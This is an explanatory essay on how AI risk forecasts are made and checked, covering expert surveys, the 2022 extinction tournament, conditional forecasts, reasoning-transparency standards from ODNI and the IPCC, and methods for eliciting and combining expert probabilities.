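# Forecasting AI risk from shared, checkable reasoning, and why the field has no agreed method

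## What a forecast of AI risk claims, and what checking it requires

An AI risk forecast gives a probability, or a range of probabilities, that artificial intelligence will cause a defined harm by a defined date. The harm can be anything from a costly accident to the death of everyone. AI company executives, academics and experienced forecasters have all published such forecasts.

Forecasts of AI risk vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, keeps a standing panel of AI experts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about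 AI risk*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives results from a tournament that the institute held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 0.38%.

This spread comes partly from differences between the forecasters and partly from differences between the questions. For the panel, a catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. In the tournament, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, as the blog Astral Codex Ten noted in *The Extinction Tournament*. A participant who was sure that AI would kill exactly 99% of humanity could therefore have answered zero to the extinction question.

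Amodei's figure has no comparable definition. In September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI disaster. Amodei said that he hated the term but gave the 25% figure, and put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%. He named no deadline and did not mention extinction. Axios told its readers that p(doom) means the probability that AI "destroys humanity", which gives some support to reading his figure as a forecast of extinction, but the definition was Axios's. His two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no room for outcomes in between, which suggests that he was speaking loosely.

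Some later accounts made the remark more specific, in different ways. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the figure to job losses and security risks. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute linked to the Axios report and reported the remark as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept his original words and described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe.

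The same forecasters can give very different probabilities depending on which event they are asked about. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' figure for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year was 2%, about one-thirtieth as high.

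There is a similar contrast between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. They divided AI risk into 24 categories and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody intervenes further. The panel's figure for the same year was 0.3%. Some of the gap may come from the definition of "catastrophic", which in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Some may also come from the two groups consisting of different people. The 18 figures can't be added into a total because the categories overlap, as the researchers warned in the study's press release on GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

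### Degrees of belief, and how to check them

All of these numbers are subjective probabilities, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a probability is often defined by a bet. Someone who gives an event 25% regards 25 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The bet is only a definition, since nobody could collect on extinction. An insurer can work out that 2% of houses in a district flood each year by counting houses, but forecasters of AI risk have no record of past worlds that built advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found the field of neural networks, has called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Tim Harford (2026) recounted in the *Financial Times*. Some critics go further and deny that such numbers have any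 basis.

A person's subjective probabilities can still be checked for consistency. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance of the same catastrophe by 2030, and extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An outsider can catch violations of these rules without waiting to see what happens.

Checking forecast probabilities against outcomes takes longer and requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Still, calibration is the usual evidence that a person's "10%" means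 10%, and it can be measured only for people who have answered many questions with known outcomes.

A single forecast of a one-off event offers no such record. Unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, either outcome is compatible with the number. In the tournament, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, which put the probability of humanity surviving to 2100 at 97% and 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but at most a few thousand people would be alive to see the result. There is only one such question, whereas a hundred independent ones would distinguish the two forecasts much better, because the experts would expect three events among them and the superforecasters fewer than one.

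Calibration on nearer-term questions might substitute for the missing record, but there is little evidence of it for advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of work on when human-level AI will arrive. Superforecasters have a record on short-range questions, but not enough time has passed to test whether it carries over to events decades away.

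### Arrival, harm given arrival, and harm by a date

People who argue over a number for AI risk often have different quantities in mind. One is a capability forecast: when will AI systems be able to do some class of work? Another is a conditional forecast of harm: if such systems exist, how likely are they to cause a given disaster? The headline figure is usually an overall probability of harm by a date, which depends on both. For a harm H, a capability C and a date T, with the vertical bar read as "given":

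P(H by T) = P(C by T) × P(H by T | C by T) + P(no C by T) × P(H by T | no C by T)

If the harm cannot happen without the capability, the last term drops out and the overall risk is a simple product.

The 2022 tournament shows why the separation matters. 80,000 Hours reported that experts and superforecasters both gave about a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100. If AI can cause extinction only once it is powerful in that sense, dividing each group's extinction forecast by 0.9 gives a conditional risk of roughly 3.3% for the experts and 0.42% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The gap is as wide as before, so the two groups disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and a perfect forecast of its arrival would have done almost nothing to bring them together.

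Capability forecasts need to distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society, as Sarma and colleagues do. They cite a survey of AI researchers to show how far apart the expected dates can be. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines, only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect the phrasing of the questions, since the review also notes that framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Either way, reading 2047 as the year in which the social consequences arrive uses a capability forecast for a purpose its makers did not intend.

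The Forecasting Research Institute reported conditional forecasts from its expert panel. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity a 1% probability by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. The unconditional medians are 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A reader cannot rebuild these overall forecasts from the conditional medians above. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% probability of rapid progress and the 2100 figures about 38%, but these should be equal because both are probabilities of the same outcome in 2030. The experts may still be consistent, because the panel also considered a scenario of moderate progress, and medians do not combine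 the way one person's probabilities do.

A forecast can also depend on what people choose to do. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* (2026) reports that when Amodei was asked in September 2026 for the chance that AI kills all humans, he told CNN that he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express some concern. He now finds it more illuminating to separate the paths on which things go well from those on which they go badly, though he attached no numbers to them. When the experts in the MIT and Queensland study assumed cost-effective mitigation, the count of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. Conditional figures like these are more useful to a government than a single overall probability because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change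 that chance.

### Four tests

The four tests below cover what a forecast needs for an outsider to check it. They are working criteria for comparing methods, not an established standard.

1. The event has a definition clear enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened.
2. The premises are visible, together with the support for each.
3. A reader can change an input and recompute the result.
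4. Something observable will later count for or against the forecast.

The exact wording of a question can decide whether an event counts as fulfilling a forecast. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because the models were already out and the question concerned their initial release. The wording also matters when the answers are reported. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that one question had asked what share of the panellists would pick each progress scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality, but the report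 presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The institute agreed to correct part of this.

The last test is the hardest to meet for the largest harms. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry had been to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe and which might be informative about the larger risks. The assumption that they are informative needs support like any other premise.

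A bare "10% by 2040" fails all four tests. It is undefined because it gives a date but no event. The event matters because, judging by the panel's figures for 2050, 10% would be alarmingly high for the death of a tenth of humanity and reassuringly low for an accident that kills fifty people. The forecast also comes without premises, so a reader who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected cannot tell how far the number ought to move, or whether the forecaster had already allowed for that. And nothing observable bears on it. Even if the forecaster meant extinction, survival to 2040 would favour a rival forecast of 2% by odds of only 1.09 to 1.

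Real statements are often a little easier to check. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans in "the next decade" at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His statement includes an event and a deadline, but by itself it gives readers no input to change and no earlier sign to watch for.

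Suppose a forecaster defines catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with AI as the direct cause, and estimates the chance of it happening by the end of 2040. She gives a 50% chance that AI systems able to do any desk-based research job will arrive by then, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by that date if they do. She treats the risk as negligible if they don't, and sets out her evidence for each figure. The total is again 10%, but readers can now substitute their own figures. A reader who puts the chance of arrival at 80% gets 16%, and one who puts the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 2% gets 1%. To give readers something they can check well before 2040, she could add that she expects AI systems to complete month-long research projects unaided by the end of 2028, and that if they can't, her 50% falls to 30% and the total to 6%.

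Her 20% may still be a guess. The four tests check only whether other people can examine a forecast, so a forecast can pass all of them and be badly wrong, and a number given without reasoning can turn out to be more accurate. Examining forecasts doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament explained their probabilities to one another for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

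## Writing down the reasoning behind a forecast

The simplest way to let other people examine a forecast is to publish the reasoning, which forecasters call a rationale, along with the number. Even a long rationale may not make clear which arguments the number depends on, how sure the author is of each one, or whether a claim comes from a careful study or a hunch. Reasoning transparency means writing in a way that makes these things clear to readers.

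Luke Muehlhauser (2017) set out a standard for explaining the reasoning behind an analysis while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, the reader needs to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took, whether the arguments are presented fairly, and what could change the author's mind. Scientific papers provide some of this information through methods sections, open data and statements of conflicts of interest. But many give little indication of how confident their authors are in particular claims, and some cite an entire book without giving a page.

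Muehlhauser makes three main recommendations to authors:

1. Open with a summary of the main conclusions, linked to the sections that argue for them.
2. Show which considerations matter most to those conclusions.
3. Say how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

He admits that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity did not make clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion more than any other evidence. A forecast of AI catastrophe that lists ten arguments with equal emphasis has the same fault, because readers cannot tell whether refuting any one of them would change the probability a great deal or not at all.

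Authors can state their confidence in words, as a probability or as a range. Muehlhauser suggests spending more effort on the claims that matter more, so "plausible" is enough for a side issue. Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk depended on how soon AI might transform society, so its staff estimated the chance of this happening within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The two figures mean that a good counterargument might push the estimate below 10% but would be unlikely to push it below 1%. In a report on when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, Muehlhauser gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years and called it "unstable and uncertain".

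Muehlhauser lists eighteen kinds of support a claim can have. The stronger ones include a separate detailed analysis by the same author and a careful examination of studies the author feels qualified to assess. The weaker ones include studies the author has only skimmed, expert opinion they can't easily judge, vague impressions from conversations, bare intuitions about how the world works, and even sources the author has forgotten. All of these are acceptable as long as the author says which one applies. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop. He told readers that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations, so they wouldn't mistake the guess for a finding.

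Muehlhauser's "extreme" example of reasoning transparency is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The review has 125 endnotes and gives a source or some other basis for nearly every substantive claim. It also includes archived copies of most sources, a list of open questions, and a link to a separate summary of the evidence that bed nets work. He thinks this much documentation is probably not worth the effort for most analysts. They can get some of the benefit with little effort by writing "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim or by mentioning that a literature review took less than an hour. He suspects from experience that these practices help readers, but he offers no test of whether they do.

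### Likelihood and confidence in two institutions

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets rules for analysts across the country's intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, contains nine standards of "tradecraft". Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also assess alternative hypotheses, name indicators that would change their judgement, and explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones.

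The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, sets out its own rules in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors must provide a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, the note suggests that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts.

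Both institutions separate likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how well founded the judgement is. A forecaster can give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election in a country she knows nothing about, but only the first estimate rests on solid knowledge. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers. IPCC authors choose among five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. They warn readers not to read these levels as probabilities.

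For likelihood, each institution ties words to numbers, but the numbers differ:

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

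A 15% risk is thus "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Neither vocabulary suits AI risk, where much of the disagreement is about small probabilities, so forecasters need to give numbers. Under Directive 203, the tournament experts' 3% for extinction would be "almost no chance", and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below the bottom of the scale.

When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC tells authors to report just that, without a probability or a level of confidence. Human extinction from AI seems to fit this description, so a team that followed the guidance strictly would publish no number for it. This is reasonable, because a number can make authors appear to know more than they do. But ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to minimise the risk of being wrong, and Muehlhauser usually gives the number and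 says that it is shaky. His approach seems better for AI risk, because governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention whether or not anyone gives them a probability, and outsiders can't recompute or score a forecast that contains no number.

People in both institutions have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence apart. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, describes the problem in the intelligence agencies. The first version of Directive 203, from 2007, did not define levels of confidence. Most agencies settled on "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seem to have fallen back on "moderate" for most products. The confusion continued after the 2015 revision. Part of the difficulty is that the same evidence bears on both measures, so analysts whose evidence is poor should not be almost certain. In the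 paper's example of a nonsensical assessment, analysts say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this.

Critics of the IPCC make similar complaints. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports that the framework has not changed since 2010, even though critics found that authors had applied it inconsistently and that the lines between its scales were unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* objects to paragraphs that end in a bare "(medium confidence)", from which readers learn little more than "we think that". AI forecasters would probably gain more from copying the traceable account and the indicators than from adopting either vocabulary.

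### A one-line forecast, rewritten

Suppose a forecaster writes, "There is a 5% chance of an AI cyber-disaster by 2030." The rewritten version below uses invented probabilities.

She first defines the event as a single cyberattack, by the end of 2030, in which AI agents carry out most of the steps and which does at least $100 billion of damage. The damage is measured by the median of insurers' published estimates. She then says her figure depends mainly on how likely an attack of that size is, and that her evidence is weakest on this point. Her two premises follow.

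| Premise | Probability | Support | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cyberattack does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2030 | 8% | The costliest attack she knows of, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, according to press reports she hasn't checked. The rest is intuition. | Low. She could defend anything from 2% to 20%. | An attack that costs over $30 billion by the end of 2028 would raise it to 15%. |
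| If so, AI agents carry out most of the steps | 60% | A simple argument that seems robust to her: attackers adopt tools that save labour. Also conversations with security staff whom she can't quote. | Moderate. She could defend 40% to 80%. | If investigators find that people did most of the work in the largest attacks of 2027 and 2028, she would lower it to 30%. |

Multiplying 8% by 60% gives 4.8%, or about 5%. The low ends of her ranges give 0.8% and the high ends 16%, and that spread reflects what she knows better than "5%" does. A critic could begin with the size of the attack, because the table gives it a range spanning a factor of ten, while the range for the role of AI spans only a factor of two. An insurance analyst with good data on cyber losses could therefore improve the forecast a great deal without knowing anything about AI. Anyone can check by the end of 2028 whether the events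 she said would change her mind have happened.

### Whether explaining improves accuracy

The rewritten forecast is easier to criticise, but it may be no more accurate. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where participants give probabilities for questions with deadlines and organisers score the answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a tournament to test whether people forecast better when someone judges their reasoning or when someone judges their results.

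The experiment ran for ten months from August 2014, with 1,850 participants and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone took the same 90-minute training course in forecasting. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three groups and scored them differently:

- The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone.
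- The process group received scores for how they worked. Half of the score came from behaviour, such as how often they made forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from fellow forecasters, about eleven per explanation, who rated how useful it was and how well it applied the training.
- The hybrid group received scores that gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

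The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome. On their scale, zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, so people judged on their explanations forecast somewhat worse than people judged on their accuracy. A comparison group who were not held accountable for either did worst, at 0.41. This suggests that either kind of accountability is better than none, but the researchers had recruited that group separately, so its members may have differed in other ways.

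This result doesn't show that writing explanations harms accuracy. The outcome group could write them too, and the experiment compared different rewards, not forecasters who explained themselves with forecasters who didn't. Counting links is also a crude way to measure good reasoning, and Chang and colleagues concede that a different system for scoring process might have done better. They tracked whether reading an explanation led people to change their own forecasts and become more accurate. By that measure, the process group's explanations were more useful. Publishing one's reasoning may help readers more than the author, which is still a good reason to do it if others are meant to build on the forecast.

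Other researchers have looked in forecasters' explanations for signs of accuracy. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyze rationales from a decade of tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They took each forecaster's first rationale on each question and kept only people who had answered at least ten questions. They trained one program on pairs of rationales from 100 questions to estimate whether the writer had used a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases. For example, when asked in 2019 about a North Korean missile launch, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. Another program scored "dialectical complexity", which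 is roughly how much a writer weighs opposing considerations instead of only giving reasons for one side.

The top forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past and scored higher on dialectical complexity. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's rationales more like those of superforecasters. These are associations, however, and good forecasters may simply think this way and record it when they write. In their supplementary analysis, Chang and colleagues found that people who applied more of the training in their explanations were more accurate, but a model that combined this with teamwork and type of accountability explained only 5% of the variation between forecasters. A well-argued rationale is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right. In a small tournament described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, one person had the best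 accuracy score from May to September and a different person wrote September's best rationale.

The questions in these tournaments were all about events at most a year or so away, and many had obvious precedents, which advanced AI lacks. The habits the software detected may matter less for forecasting AI risk, or good comparison classes may be harder to find.

Having to explain one's reasoning can also backfire. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis notes that accountability can make analysts more self-critical or more self-justifying, and can change what they say without changing what they think. Someone who has to defend a published AI forecast to an employer or funder may put more work into the defence than into the forecast.

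### What authors cannot or will not write down

Even forecasters who want to explain their reasoning may find that it takes too long. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that tournaments discourage full rationales because organisers need many questions to identify the best forecasters. At ten hours a question, a thirty-question tournament would take 300 hours.

Open Philanthropy gave up on near-complete disclosure partly for this reason. It had begun as an offshoot of GiveWell and shared its commitment to openness. In an early post, Open Philanthropy reported that public write-ups often took weeks or months to get from draft to publication, because the organisations they discussed had to be comfortable with the wording. Its staff still thought the effort worthwhile, because drafting improved their thinking and readers could trace any surprising claim to its support.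 They doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but thought spot checks were enough to build trust.

By September 2016 the organisation had decided to stop writing in detail about every grant. Its co-founder announced this in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016), adding that it was using the word "transparency" less because the word suggested completeness. His main example was AI. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many other people, and still gave only a broad outline of reasoning that drew on many conversations with experts. Readers could not see the full case, so they offered few useful criticisms. Publishing also carried risks in controversial areas. Opponents could anticipate a grantee's plans or harass those involved, and readers could misinterpret the organisation's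 views and damage its reputation. The staff who recommended grants also no longer wrote the public versions, so each one had become an extra task.

These reasons are persuasive for a funder, which can make good grants even if outsiders can't follow its reasoning, but less so for someone who publishes a probability of catastrophe in the hope that governments will act on it. Karnofsky himself accepts that near-complete disclosure suits GiveWell, because it exists to make recommendations to the public.

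Some evidence can't be published. Experts may speak frankly only in private, intelligence sources need protection, and AI companies hold test results that outsiders never see. Authors can still describe such evidence without revealing it, as ODNI does by requiring analysts to describe the quality, access and possible bias of their sources. The reader then knows what kind of evidence there is but has to trust the author about what it shows.

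Other judgements are hard to explain because the author doesn't know where they came from. When Muehlhauser estimated the probability that various animals are conscious, he warned that he had limited access to the reasons why his brain had produced those numbers. He began with intuitive probabilities, then reflected on what seemed to be influencing them, and last filled in a table that rated the animals on four factors. Readers who saw the published table might have assumed that he had calculated the probabilities from it.

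Few authors are as open about the order in which they worked, and many may not remember it correctly. Karvetski and colleagues note that people's later reports of how they reached a judgement are a poor guide to what they were thinking at the time. This weakens one of the main benefits of a transparent forecast, because if the forecaster chose the premises after the number, a reader who changes a premise and recomputes gets a consistent answer, but not necessarily the one the forecaster would have given. The same doubt applies to the explanations that AI systems give for their forecasts.

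Naming indicators in advance provides a partial check. Suppose a cyberattack does $40 billion of damage in 2028 and the forecaster in the example keeps her forecast at 8%. Unless she can point to other news that offsets the attack, readers will have good grounds to think her forecast never depended on the reasons she gave.

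## Surveys and panels of experts

A written rationale lets readers examine one person's thinking, while surveys and panels collect forecasts from many people. This shows how widely informed people disagree and makes the result depend less on who is asked. The simplest version is the one-shot survey, in which people answer a questionnaire once, without seeing anyone else's answers.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, held in 2016. The invitation went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round they widened the invitation to six conferences and journals,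 and 2,778 researchers took part.

The researchers used two wordings to ask when AI would outperform humans at everything. They asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 people about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

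These dates should be close together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by firms, which Sarma and colleagues associate with the later date, cannot explain the 69-year gap unless people ignored the instruction in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It may be a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question about the same event is presented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* called it a framing effect in a section heading of the 2024 preprint, but the journal version refers only to "differences". The questions had different lead-ins. Before people gave a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck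 drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give later dates. Only the task version asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The researchers found a clearer framing effect by splitting respondents at random. Half said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. The results don't show which version is closer to what people believe. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

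Grace and colleagues calculated that date by fitting a curve to each person's three points, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. The result is also not the median respondent's answer, although reports often describe it that way. Suppose five people put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 60%, 60%, 60%, 10% and 10%. Most of them think arrival by then is more likely than not, but the average is 40%, so the reported date would be later than 2047.

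AI Impacts released the code for a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data in December 2024, so outsiders can check the analysis, but not why a respondent chose a year such as 2047 over 2116.

The fourth round came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098. The researchers collected the answers in December 2024, so the forecasts were 21 months old when published. About 10% of the people invited replied. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team found people to invite.

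In the same round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% in 2023. The question has no deadline, and "disempowerment" could cover outcomes in which everyone survives. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave a median of 10%. How prominent the risk seems also depends on how the question is asked. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about a likelier harm.

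### Structured elicitation

Respondents to a one-shot survey have no chance to discover that they have misread a question or overlooked a fact. Structured elicitation, a planned procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, is meant to fix this.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts anonymous and takes them through several rounds:

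1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again.
4. The organisers repeat this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers settle, and combine the final ones.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. However, they may drift towards the middle of the group's views just because it is the middle.

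In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts make two private estimates with a single discussion in between. They first research the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see one another's figures and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure everyone understands the question the same way and hears the evidence on each side. The experts don't have to agree. Each then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

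Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, devised a method that gives some experts more weight than others. The organisers add test questions from the experts' field to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. Someone whose ranges miss eight times gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges count for more, because anyone can avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

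Cooke's method is attractive for AI risk because it weights experts by measured performance instead of reputation. But it works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. Organisers could write test questions about next year's AI systems, but nobody knows whether people who answer those well are also better at judging the chance of a catastrophe in 2050. The three panels described below weight every expert equally in their headline figures.

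### Combining the answers

An analyst can combine the experts' probabilities into one by taking the median, the mean or the geometric mean of odds. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of experts. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. The analyst then multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and converts the result O back into a probability, O/(1 + O).

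The choice makes little difference when experts roughly agree. On AI risk their answers can differ a thousandfold, and then it matters a great deal, as these invented answers from five experts show:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 90% | 2% | 20.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.0001%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 2% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

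The highest answers dominate the mean. The mean suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which one. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme answers in both directions, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the effect of careless respondents but also discards the views of a well-informed minority. In the fourth AI Impacts round, the mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. No rule suits every purpose, so a panel that publishes all its individual answers is more useful than one that publishes only a summary.

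### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test what happens when experts and superforecasters have a long time to argue. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

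Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would say, and rewarded them for accuracy. This gives participants a reason to listen to the other side. But it can't show whether a forecast is correct, because someone who knows that the whole group is wrong does best by predicting the group's wrong answer.

The arguments barely changed anyone's forecasts. Besides the extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38%, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which draws on a report in *The Economist*, gives medians of 12% for the AI experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters.

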